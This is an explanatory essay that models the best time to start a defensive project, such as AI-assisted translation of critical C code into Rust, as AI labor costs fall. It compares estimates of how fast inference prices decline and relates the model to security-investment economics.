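# When to start a defensive project while AI labor gets cheaper: decision models and their inputs

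## The choice between building now and waiting for cheaper AI

A *defensive project* is work that reduces the harm from a specific threat, and it helps only once it is complete and in use. Examples include hardening software, screening DNA orders for dangerous pathogens, and building a tool that catches misbehaving AI systems. AI models can now do a growing part of such work. This *AI labor*, which a project buys as computation, is quickly getting cheaper, so a team that waits to start will pay less but risks the threat arriving before the defense is ready.

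### The Great Refactor

In August 2025, Bradley and Sastry proposed a project that illustrates this choice. Their essay for the Institute for Progress (a think tank in Washington), *The Great Refactor*, called for the US government to help fund a non-profit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of critical open-source code into the programming language Rust before 2030. They estimated the cost at roughly $100 million over five years.

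Most of that code is in C and C++, which leave programmers to manage memory by hand. Nothing in these languages stops a program from reading past the end of a block of memory or writing to a block it has already released. An attacker who finds such a memory-safety flaw may be able to crash the program, read secrets from it or run their own code. Bradley and Sastry attribute around 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to these flaws. Heartbleed, a 2014 memory-safety flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let outsiders read private data from a server's memory, including keys. OpenSSL had five core developers at the time. The flaw affected at least half a million servers, and the cleanup cost an estimated $500 million or more.

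Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, rejects most such mistakes before the software runs. Translation therefore removes a whole class of flaw at once. The project counts as defensive because its benefit consists almost entirely of attacks that fail. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reported about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust in Google's Android, against about 1,000 per million in its C and C++. The Rust figure rests on a single near miss in five million lines, so it is better read as "very few" than as a precise rate. Android also got most of its gain by writing new code in Rust, not by translating old code. The NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, and the cybersecurity agency CISA likewise told organizations in joint guidance that moving to a memory-safe language does not require a complete rewrite.

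Bradley and Sastry expect savings of about $2 billion. They assume that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, that attackers exploit about 0.5% of flaws, that a fix costs $3,000, and that 70% of flaws are memory-safety flaws. Each flaw therefore costs $27,000, of which $24,000 is expected damage and $3,000 is repair. Savings of $2 billion would require roughly 100,000 flaws of all kinds in the 100 million lines, or one per thousand lines, which looks reasonable compared with Android's numbers. The total depends heavily on the $4.8 million and 0.5% figures, though, and either could be several times too high or too low.

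Bradley and Sastry's budget adds up to $98 million, of which about $70 million goes to staff and only $5 million to tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Waiting lowers only the cost of work that AI can do. Let *L* be the cost of that work at today's prices. In the current budget *L* is $5 million, so a funder who waits can save at most that much. But the plan also includes fifteen Rust engineers to validate the translations, who cost about $21 million over five years with benefits and taxes. If AI could take over their checking, *L* would be several times larger. Setting *L* at the full $100 million simplifies worked examples, but it assumes that AI does everything, which is well beyond what Bradley and Sastry planned.

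### What a month of waiting does

Each month of delay makes the AI part of the work cheaper but leaves the libraries exposed for another month. Less than a year after the proposal, Sumner (2026) gave an example of the first effect in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, which describes porting Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at a time and translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that doing it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

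That comes to 31 cents a line. At that rate, 100 million lines would cost $31 million, six times the token budget of the Great Refactor, though this extrapolation is crude and Sumner doesn't make it. So the proposal's budget depended on either cheaper future models or a much lighter process.

Other code will probably be harder to port. Bun's test suite had more than a million checks that worked regardless of the program's language, and many small C libraries have nothing like it. Even with those tests, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and about 4% of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, where Rust relaxes some of its guarantees. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which makes the model. In a case closer to the proposal, Google's security team used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, in Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust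 Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reported that the new version kept the original's speed and that the AI translations still needed human oversight.

The cost of exposure is harder to see because there are no losses until an attack happens. It may also rise. Bradley and Sastry warn that attackers are already using AI to automate parts of their work, so the progress that makes the translation cheaper also makes it cheaper to find flaws to exploit.

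The *lead time*, D, is the time from starting a project to having the defense in use. The Great Refactor allows three to five years, and most of that time depends little on the price of computation. Someone has to pick the libraries, win over their maintainers and get users to install the translated versions, which protect only those who install them. Organizations are often slow to update software that works.

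### The argument for waiting

At the start of 2025, an AI safety researcher argued for delay using an old puzzle about space travel called the wait calculation. A probe that leaves for Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after one that leaves in 2040, because engines improve in the meantime. Research code seemed similar. Tools had saved the researcher more coding time every year since 2021, and AI agents could already do programming tasks that take machine-learning researchers up to two hours. Progress on softer skills, such as having ideas, had been slower. The researcher resolved not to start bigger projects without a clear reason to do them now, and to leave the rest as written plans until an agent could carry them out. As a rough prior, the researcher suggested that total coding time halves every year. On that assumption, anyone planning a large project should be able to explain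 why doing it now is better than doing it in two years with a quarter of the engineering.

The researcher also checked the idea against five papers from 2024 that they had worked on:

- A method for extracting part of a commercial language model came at the right time, since there is rarely a reason to sit on a vulnerability.
- A survey of open safety problems was well timed too, mainly because other researchers used it as a reference.
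- A report on a contest in prompt injection (hiding hostile instructions in a model's input) was too early. It tested models that soon went out of date, and the same paper in 2026 would have taken less work and had more relevant results.
- A study of how models refuse harmful requests was on time, because others quickly built on it.
- A 56-page paper on checking AI forecasters for consistency was too early. Good AI forecasters did not exist yet, and a quick 15-page version might have been the better use of time.

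The researcher concluded that half of the papers were mistimed, though the share was closer to two in five based on the individual verdicts. The sample is small, and the researcher was grading their own work in hindsight. The audit also ignored other things that make a paper matter less, such as another group publishing the same result a week later.

The first exception to the rule is security work that loses value with delay, such as finding vulnerabilities before attackers do. Work that unblocks other researchers or builds lasting skills is also exempt. The Great Refactor falls under both the rule and the first exception, because it is about as engineering-heavy as a project can be and is valuable only if it is ready before an attack.

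A later forum post, *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, takes an intermediate position. It recommends writing a proposal for an engineering-heavy project, then turning to work that is tractable now. It argues that doing ten small projects in six months and a big one in the next two would often beat spending seven months on the big one alone. But the post also recommends building infrastructure and experience early, because fitting AI into real projects takes time even once the AI is good enough. It quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who imagined a year of threefold and a year of tenfold acceleration, and guessed that integration delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work might cancel half the benefit. A team planning a defensive project can therefore start on the parts with long lead times while it waits for AI to make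 the rest cheaper.

### The argument for starting early

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt draw a different lesson from the same falling costs in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published in March 2025 by the research organization Forethought. The essay covers tools that could help humanity through the transition to advanced AI, such as better information security and monitoring for pandemic pathogens. They concede that markets will build most useful applications soon after they become feasible, so a deliberate push might speed up popular ones by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by many months or even years.

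Their central claim is that a small gain in time can matter a great deal if it changes which capability arrives first. Suppose AI will become able to find and exploit flaws in old C code at about the same time as it becomes able to translate that code reliably. If translation comes second, attackers have a window to exploit the flaws. Getting translation three months sooner might close that window, and those months would then be worth far more than their share of the cost. If translation was already going to arrive a year before the attacks, getting it three months sooner gains very little.

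Forethought also accepts that some current work will soon be obsolete, and that people can spend their time on something else where they could realistically wait and have the work done cheaply later. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that automation might make today's investment trivially easy to repeat once costs have fallen. It argues that speeding something up is still worthwhile if the gain arrives at a crucial time or lasts. It also suggests looking for work that the market underfunds and that AI will be slow to automate. The market clearly underfunds volunteer-run libraries. AI will not be slow to automate translation, although it may be slow to automate getting people to adopt the result.

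Researchers disagree about *scaffolding*, the specialized software that engineers build around a model to get better work out of it. Bradley and Sastry see little sense in spending heavily on it for translation, since better general models should solve much of the problem by default. Forethought thinks scaffolding can be worth building even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete, as long as it helps during a critical period. Who is right about a given project depends mostly on when the threat is due. If an attack is likely this year, a tool is worth building even if it will be useful for only a year.

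### Four inputs

The *start date*, s, is the number of years from now until the project begins. Four inputs determine which start date is best.

**Cost decline** is how fast AI labor gets cheaper. Much of it comes from falls in the *inference price*, the cost of running a trained model on a task. If the decline has a continuous yearly rate g, work that costs L today costs L·e^(−gs) after s years. Popular figures give the decline as a multiple, such as "tenfold a year", and g is the natural logarithm of that multiple.

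| Fall in cost over a year | g | Fall in the first month | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 9% | 7.6 months |
| 5-fold | 1.61 | 13% | 5.2 months |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 17% | 3.6 months |
| 13-fold | 2.56 | 19% | 3.2 months |

The safety researcher's prior that coding time halves each year implies a much slower decline, with a g of 0.69. The rate of decline affects how soon the Bun port's cost of 31 cents a line would fall to the 5 cents that the Great Refactor budgeted for tokens. That would take nine or ten months if costs fall 10-fold a year, and about twenty months if they fall 3-fold.

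**Capability growth** determines the *feasibility date*, the first date on which AI can do the work to the required standard. Before then, a low price doesn't help. Capability can grow quickly. In February 2026 Andreas Kling ported about 25,000 lines of the Ladybird browser from C++ to Rust in two weeks, steering AI agents with hundreds of small prompts, according to an account that Willison (2026) quotes. The Bun port came less than three months later and covered more than twenty times as many lines in less time. The comparison is imperfect because Kling directed the agents closely by hand, while Sumner ran a large automated process.

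**Hazard** is how likely the threat is to arrive while the defense is missing. The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance per year that it arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. With h at 0.1, the chance is about one in ten over the next year, and about six in ten that the threat still has not come after five. The *avoidable loss*, B, is the harm that a finished defense would prevent if the threat came. Multiplying the two gives the *expected loss per year of delay*, hB. Taking the Great Refactor's $2 billion as B, that is $200 million a year. (This is a loose use of the figure, which already averages over flaws that nobody exploits.)

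**Timeline uncertainty** means that nobody knows the other three inputs, which are the cost decline, the feasibility date and the hazard. These also tend to move together, because a world in which AI improves very fast probably has both cheap translation and capable attackers early. It is therefore safer to work with a few *timeline scenarios* than to use an average for each input separately. Each scenario assumes one pace of AI progress and gives the three inputs values consistent with it.

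### Models that cover part of the decision

No established model takes all four inputs and returns the best start date, usually written s*. The wait calculation accounts for falling costs but not for a threat. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, handles hazard rates, and forecasts of AI capability provide feasibility dates, but neither accounts for budgets.

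Real-options models measure *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a company can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. Deployment has an irreversible cost, and a company that deploys early benefits from only part of later AI progress. A pilot costs less and gives the company information it can use in its decision. Waiting costs nothing up front, but the company learns nothing about its own operations. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to commit later, which is also the safety researcher's argument.

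The same paper, following a 2004 warning by the management scholars Adner and Levinthal, notes that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if, among other things, the downside is bounded. That condition is harder to meet in defense. A company that waits to deploy AI gives up some earnings, but if a funder waits to secure much of the internet's infrastructure, an attack may come in the meantime and cause losses many times the cost of the project.

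When scenarios favor different start dates, decision analysis can rank the dates by *regret*, which is how much worse a date turns out than the best one for the scenario that occurs. Calculating regret requires an estimate of the loss for every start date in every scenario, and there is no standard formula for that loss in defensive projects. Anyone who wants one has to build it from these parts and state the assumptions used to combine them.

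## Writing the choice as a cost to minimize

The best start date is the one that minimizes the combined dollar cost of AI labor and the added exposure from waiting. The model below doesn't come from a published source, but its algebra matches that of an older problem about when to buy a computer.

### The two costs

The first cost is the price of the AI work on the start date s, which is L·e^(−gs).

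The second cost is the expected harm from a threat that arrives during the wait. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that it arrives within s years is 1 − e^(−hs), so the expected loss is B(1 − e^(−hs)). When hs is small, this is close to the simpler hB·s. At a hazard of 5% a year, the exact chance of arrival is 4.9% over one year and 22% over five, while the approximation gives 5% and 25%. The approximation always overstates the loss slightly, which biases the choice toward starting early.

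The total expected cost of starting at s is then

C(s) = L·e^(−gs) + hB·s + costs that do not depend on s

The last item covers everything that the start date can't change, such as office rent and harm that the defense would not stop. It also includes the expected loss during the lead time D, if D is the same whenever the project starts. That loss can be the largest cost, but it has no effect on the best start date. With an expected loss of $100 million a year and a three-year lead time, it is about $300 million.

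The formula assumes that AI can already do the work to the required standard, that g, h and B stay constant, and that the team builds the defense even if an attack comes during the wait. It also assumes a risk-neutral funder, who treats a 5% chance of losing $2 billion the same as a certain loss of $100 million.

### When waiting pays

At the start, the price of the work falls at a rate of gL dollars a year, and each year of waiting adds hB in expected losses. Waiting therefore pays only if gL is greater than hB. As the price drops there is less left to save, so the yearly saving shrinks to gL·e^(−gs) while the expected loss per year stays the same. The team should start when the two are equal. Solving gL·e^(−gs) = hB for s gives

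s* = ln(gL/hB) / g

If gL is less than hB, the formula gives a negative number and the team should start now. Equivalently, the team should start once the price of the AI work has dropped to hB/g, which is about five months of expected loss if the price falls tenfold each year.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, derived the same formula in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They asked how long to put off a large calculation when the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months. At that pace, any job that would take less than 26 months on a current machine finishes earliest if it starts immediately. For a longer job, it is better to wait and buy a faster computer. The best wait for a 41-month job, for instance, is about a year, and the job then finishes about three months sooner than if it had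 started at once. Dividing C(s) by hB turns the defensive problem into theirs, with L/hB in place of the job's length and 1/g in place of the 26 months.

### The translation project in numbers

Suppose that the Great Refactor costs $100 million and AI does all of it, so L is $100 million. Prices fall tenfold a year (g = 2.3), the hazard is 5% a year, and B is $2 billion. The expected loss per year of delay is $100 million, and the price of the work initially falls at a rate of $230 million a year, so some waiting pays. The best wait is ln(2.3)/2.3 = 0.36 years, or 4.3 months. These are the costs in millions of dollars, rounded:

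| Start | Price of the work | Expected loss while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| After 2 months | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| After 4.3 months | 43 | 36 | 80 |
| After 6 months | 32 | 50 | 82 |
| After 12 months | 10 | 100 | 110 |

After a year the work costs a tenth as much, yet the total cost is higher than if the team had started at once. Waiting more than about ten months is worse than starting immediately. The total barely changes around the best start date, though, and a team that starts two months late loses only about $3 million.

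The $2 billion is illustrative. It equals the savings that Bradley and Sastry expect from the project, but their figure adds up many small losses, at $4.8 million for each exploited flaw, while B in the worked example is the harm from one very large event. Their loss per flaw is roughly the average cost of a data breach in 2024, which was $4.88 million according to IBM figures cited by Choi (2026) in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*. Bradley and Sastry put the damage from Slammer, WannaCry and Heartbleed in the billions of dollars each, so $2 billion is a reasonable size for such an event. An average of $4.8 million per flaw barely accounts for events like these, since the cleanup after Heartbleed alone cost about a hundred times as much.

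Their figure is still useful as a check on hB. They attach no period to the $2 billion, and the answer depends on it. Over 20 years the savings come to $100 million a year, as in the example. Over ten years they come to $200 million a year, and the best wait shrinks to about three weeks. Over five years they come to $400 million a year, and the team should start now. (If the harm really is a steady stream of small breaches, hB·s is exact and not a shortcut.)

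### A limit on waiting that needs no price forecast

The cost decline rate is hard to estimate, but a planner can limit the wait without it. Fix L, h and B, and let g vary. If prices fall slowly, waiting saves too little to be worth the risk. If they fall extremely fast, the work is soon almost free and there is no reason to stay exposed any longer. The longest best wait is somewhere between these extremes. The derivative of s* with respect to g is (1 − ln(gL/hB))/g², which is zero when gL/hB equals e, about 2.72. At that point

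s* = L / (e·hB)

In the example this limit is 0.37 years, or 4.4 months, reached when prices fall about 15-fold a year. Someone who expects a 5-fold fall and someone who expects a 100-fold fall should therefore agree that waiting six months is too long. The limit gets much shorter as the AI part of the project gets smaller. With the $5 million that Bradley and Sastry actually budget for tokens, it is about a week.

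The limit holds if prices fall by a constant percentage each year or if the decline slows down, but it can fail if the decline speeds up. For example, suppose the work costs $100 million for the next ten months and then becomes almost free because a new model can do it. Waiting ten months would cost about $83 million in expected losses, which is less than the $100 million for starting now. A looser limit holds whenever the hazard is constant. Waiting can never save more than L, so a wait longer than L/hB, here one year, always loses money.

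### Variants of the model

Few defenses stop all the harm they are aimed at. Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to move to other kinds of flaws and to social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and many organizations will be slow to install the new libraries. If the defense removes only a fraction q of the harm, qB replaces B. With q at one half, the best wait in the example grows from 4.3 months to 8, because each month of delay now allows half as much preventable harm. This is a reason to wait only if q doesn't depend on the start date. If an early start gives the team more time to win over maintainers and users, q will be higher, and the model leaves out that benefit.

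A planner can ignore discounting because AI prices are falling much faster than any normal discount rate. If the funder discounts future money at a rate r, the best start date becomes ln((g + r)L/hB)/g. A 5% annual rate lengthens the wait in the example from 4.3 months to 4.5.

A fixed cost that does not fall, such as legal work or outreach to users, does not change s*, but it does affect whether the project is worth doing. It also matters when a planner splits the budget, because money spent on fixed costs is not part of L.

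That last point changes the answer for the Great Refactor. If AI can do only 40% of the $100 million project, L is $40 million and the price initially falls at $92 million a year, which is less than the $100 million in expected losses. The team should start now, because waiting 4.3 months would raise the total from $100 million to about $114 million. The break-even L is $43 million, and L in Bradley and Sastry's real budget is well below that. Their $5 million for tokens gives a saving of $12 million a year, and adding the $21 million for engineers who validate the translations raises it to only $60 million. The 4.3-month wait therefore depends on AI doing nearly everything and on prices falling fast. The early 2025 post that made the argument for waiting, *you should delay engineering heavy research*, suggested that coding time halves each year. At that rate, even an L of $100 million initially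 saves only $69 million a year, and the team should start now.

A project that divides into separate parts can have several start dates, since the rule depends only on the ratio of hB to L. Each part should start now if its expected loss per year is more than g times its cost, which is 2.3 times if costs fall tenfold a year. Suppose a fifth of the code carries four fifths of the risk. That fifth costs $20 million to translate and has an expected loss of $80 million a year, so it should start now. The rest costs $80 million to translate but has an expected loss of only $20 million a year, so it can wait almost a year. The total is about $48 million, compared with $80 million if everything starts on the same day. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that losses from different libraries add up. But Bradley and Sastry already plan to rank libraries by popularity, maintenance,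 security importance and difficulty of translation, which would supply most of what the calculation needs.

### When the loss has no agreed price

The model needs a dollar value for B. Analysts can estimate this to within a factor of ten for a data breach, but there is no agreed value for human extinction or a pandemic that could end civilization. If B is set high enough, hB is always greater than gL and the team should start now whatever the work costs. The same is true of every other project against extinction, so a funder can't use the model to choose between them.

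The assumption of risk neutrality also fails when a loss could be catastrophic. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which introduced the standard model of security spending, assumes that the loss is finite and below some very large number. They wrote that their model is not intended for national or public assets, or for cases where a loss could be catastrophic, because decision-makers would then pay extra to avoid the gamble. The Great Refactor would protect public assets, so it is close to the limit of where the model applies, even though its losses can be priced.

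For catastrophic threats, a planner can drop B and minimize the probability of being late, subject to a budget. A project is late if the threat arrives before the defense is in use, which has probability 1 − e^(−h(s+D)). The cost of the work must be no more than the budget M. The probability only rises with s, so the best date is the first one that the team can afford:

s = ln(L/M) / g

Any fixed costs should be subtracted from M first. With L at $100 million and a budget of $50 million, that date is 3.6 months away. With a hazard of 5% a year and a lead time of three years, the chance of being late is 15.2%, compared with 13.9% if the funder pays the full $100 million and the team starts now. The extra $50 million therefore lowers the chance of being late by 1.3 percentage points, or about $39 million per point, which the funder can compare with the price of reducing risk by a point elsewhere.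 Cutting 3.6 months from the lead time would lower the chance by the same amount and might be cheaper.

A fixed budget still implies a value for B. In the base model, the team starts when the price has fallen to hB/g, so a funder who could raise more but stops at $50 million is acting as if B were $2.3 billion. Few people would accept so low a figure for the loss from human extinction.

Other situations call for changing the model but not the objective. Examples are a hazard that rises over time, a lead time that shrinks as AI improves, and a pilot that could reveal the true cost.

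### How much to spend, and when

Gordon and Loeb's model answers a different question about the same kind of problem. A firm has some information to protect. An attack comes with probability t, succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing extra, and causes a loss λ. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v). Each dollar helps less than the one before, and no amount brings the chance to zero. The firm picks the z that maximizes

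[v − S(z, v)]·tλ − z

At the best z, the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad classes of S, the best z is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vtλ. They also found that the most vulnerable information is not always the best to protect, because it can be extremely expensive to secure. Similarly, in the rule for separate libraries, the risk matters only relative to the cost.

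Everything in their model happens at a single instant, and they note that it leaves out the time value of money. It therefore has no start date, and applying it to the Great Refactor requires choosing a period over which to count losses, which the model doesn't help with. If the period is one year, the expected loss is $100 million and the firm should spend at most $37 million. If it is five years, the limit is roughly $180 million. The $100 million project is over the one-year limit but under the five-year limit.

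The 1/e limit on security spending and the 1/e limit on waiting come from the same mathematics. The expected loss during the wait corresponds to the money spent on security, and today's price L corresponds to the loss that the spending is meant to reduce. Accepting more expected loss by waiting lowers the price, just as spending more on security lowers the chance of a breach. The expected loss during the best wait is therefore never more than 37% of L, or $37 million in the example. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) proves that the 37% limit on spending holds whenever the breach probability is log-convex in spending, meaning that each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same percentage as the last one or by a smaller percentage. The same proof works for waiting, so the limit still holds when the price decline slows, but not when it accelerates.

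The 37% figure is often stated too broadly. *Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security* (2007), from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, where both economists taught, described spending above it as generally uneconomical. But Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* had already given a case in which the best spending is up to 50%. For open-source software, the most important exception concerns harm to outsiders. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) reviews a later version of the model that counts this harm. Once it is at least 172% of the firm's own expected loss, the best spending for society can exceed the firm's entire expected loss. When volunteers maintain a library, nearly all of the harm falls on outsiders, so a public funder should use everyone's losses in B, as the worked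 example does.

Krutilla and colleagues also add time to the model. They treat security as an asset that wears out at a rate δ and has to earn a return r, and the firm chooses how much to hold over an infinite horizon. Because the asset lasts for more than one period, its yearly cost is lower than in the original model, so the firm should hold more. If prices are constant, the solution is a constant level of security, so there is still no reason to wait. They note in a footnote that costs that change over time need to be evaluated across periods.

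The closest published precedent for falling defense costs is Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021), *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies*. They add up Gordon and Loeb's net benefit over several periods and introduce a more productive technology partway through, using the example of software that spots attacks from unusual behavior in large datasets. They conclude that the best level of spending drops when the new technology arrives, since the same protection costs less. Krutilla and colleagues, however, found this effect ambiguous in their model, because a firm may respond to cheaper protection by buying more. Percia David and colleagues also don't let a firm hold back spending in one period to buy better protection in the next, which is the choice that the start date represents.

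Real-options versions of the Gordon-Loeb model solve for both when and how much to invest, but in these versions the benefit of waiting is information about the threat, not cheaper work. A 2025 extension lets attacks come in clusters, so that one attack makes others more likely for a while. The best policy is to adjust spending as attacks occur. This suits a firm that can change its security budget every month, but a translation project helps only when it is finished, and it may be too late to start one once a cluster begins.

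More recent models still address how much to spend. In Choi's model, a firm chooses its AI use and security spending together. It may use less AI as the technology improves, because more capable systems have broader access and so do more damage when compromised. In Majumdar and Chavan's *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender divides a budget between finding flaws and repairing them. The attacker sees this choice before deciding how hard to search, so enough spending can deter the attack altogether. In the base model, by contrast, h is the same whatever the team does. That is a fair approximation for C libraries that many unrelated attackers are already searching, but a poor one for a single well-funded adversary, who might attack sooner after learning that a defense is coming.

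## Estimating how fast the cost of the work will fall

The formula for the best start date depends on L, today's price of the work that AI can do, and g, the yearly rate at which that price falls. Published estimates of how fast prices fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. These estimates measure different things, so a planner needs the one that most closely matches the work the project will buy.

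### The measurements

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, analyzes five benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. For each score on each test, it works out the cheapest way to reach that score at different dates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes the result as an average fall in cost of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

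Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, which they kept in a March 2026 revision. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, and took the old prices from archived web pages. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks test hard science questions, competition mathematics and, in SWE-bench Verified, the repair of real software bugs. They then fitted

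log(price) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

where t is time and the logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. With t in years and natural logs, β₂ is the yearly change in the log price at a fixed score, so g is −β₂. The main fit uses only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. Across all models, the decline is slower by almost a factor of two.

Costs have fallen faster on hard programming tasks. On WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, which is 64-fold a year. Three reasonable ways of fitting the trend line give halving times from 1.7 to 2.4 months, or between 33-fold and 146-fold a year. Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises in languages that include C++ and Rust, gives halving times between 1.0 and 2.4 months, based on little more than a year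 of data. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026), a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, estimates a fall of about 30-fold a year, using cost per task on a broad index of capability.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower price decline from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. It builds a hedonic index, which economists use for products that keep improving. The index estimates how price depends on quality in each month, then compares the price of the same quality across months. By this measure, the log price per token fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40% a year, from January 2025 to July 2026.

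| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML data | Cost of a given score on hard coding tasks | 64-fold | 4.2 |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given general capability | 30-fold | 3.4 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score on five benchmarks | 13-fold | 2.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 1.6 to 2.3 |
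| Zhu | List price per token across the market, at constant quality | 1.7-fold | 0.5 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from which level of performance the analyst holds fixed. Roodman and Bye estimate that a newly reached level gets 75-fold cheaper a year at first, and 4.7-fold cheaper a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern within one science test, where the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year across milestones, but doubted that the fastest would last.

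The most striking price drop in Roodman and Bye's essay is for scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could do this for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for 0.04 cents. That 725-fold drop works out to about 80-fold a year, six times the average across their benchmarks. The period measured starts when the capability was still new and expensive and ends with the launch of a very cheap model, so a planner who used the 80-fold rate would be relying on the steepest part of a decline that slows over time.

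The estimated rate also depends on the benchmark. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Companies make cheap models partly by distillation, or training a small model on the output of a large one, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. For this reason, an Epoch AI essay that estimated a 5- to 10-fold annual fall warned that some of it might be an artifact. A large code translation is a long, general task, and the essay also suggested that models below a certain size may never be good at such tasks, however developers train them, which would eventually slow the decline.

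Test questions can also leak into training data. Zhu was able to run one leakage check on nine older benchmarks and found signs consistent with leakage in six. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated price decline by 0.40 to 0.51 a year under two of Zhu's three statistical methods, a large change relative to the main estimate of 0.51.

Zhu's figure is low mostly because it covers the whole market, including models that no price-conscious buyer would choose. It also measures the price of tokens rather than the cost of finishing a task. Zhu tried to measure cost per completed task too and could not establish a decline, but the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. Zhu accepts that this analysis can't test Epoch's result.

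Still, two of Zhu's findings matter to anyone planning to wait. First, nearly all of the gain goes to customers who switch to new models. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so a customer who stayed with the same model saw its price fall by only 0.07 a year in logs. Second, the decline comes in steps. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when several cheap models came out, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. The data probably end just before another step, since the newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026.

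That cut also shows that prices can fall fivefold without a new model, because sellers can lower their margins or accept losses. To separate these effects from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any provider can download and run, so competition keeps the markup small. They divided the price trend for these models by the fall in hardware prices. This left a decline of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. In log terms, that is between half and two thirds of the full 5- to 10-fold decline. The rest came from cheaper hardware and from competition, which can't lower prices further once the markup is gone. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's essay, a reader named Nils Lehr raised a related worry, that investors are covering AI companies' losses and prices would have fallen more slowly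 without this subsidy.

### Fixed capability and the frontier

All the estimates above hold capability constant, but the cost of running the best available model rose over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because frontier models are larger and generate far more text while reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Roughly half of the measured progress on the science exam was associated with higher spending per run.

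Two teams buying AI labor in the same market can see their costs move in opposite directions. Suppose a job costs $165,000 today. If the price of a fixed capability falls 7-fold a year, a team that needs only today's quality pays about $24,000 next year. A team that insists on next year's best model, which costs three times as much to run, pays $495,000. More generally, total spending can rise while the unit price falls. In an example from IMD (2026), a business school, a unit of AI work drops from a dollar to ten cents, but the job grows from one unit to 50, so the bill rises to five dollars. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after an agentic coding tool spread to 5,000 of its engineers.

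A project can count on its work getting cheaper if its standard is fixed and some current model already meets it. For example, a Rust translation of a given C library has to behave the same way as the original, and the Bun port showed that a frontier model of mid-2026 could do something similar at scale. But a team trying to find vulnerabilities before attackers do has to keep up with the attackers' models, so its standard rises every year and it pays frontier prices. The Great Refactor includes both kinds of work, so the translation should get cheaper, but the security testing of the translated libraries may not.

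If no model can yet do a project's work, that work has no AI price to extrapolate. Its cost starts to fall at the feasibility date, from whatever a frontier model costs then.

### What scarce computing capacity could do

A shortage of chips could slow or reverse the decline in cost. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If demand for agents grows even faster than that capacity, providers can raise prices or ration access.

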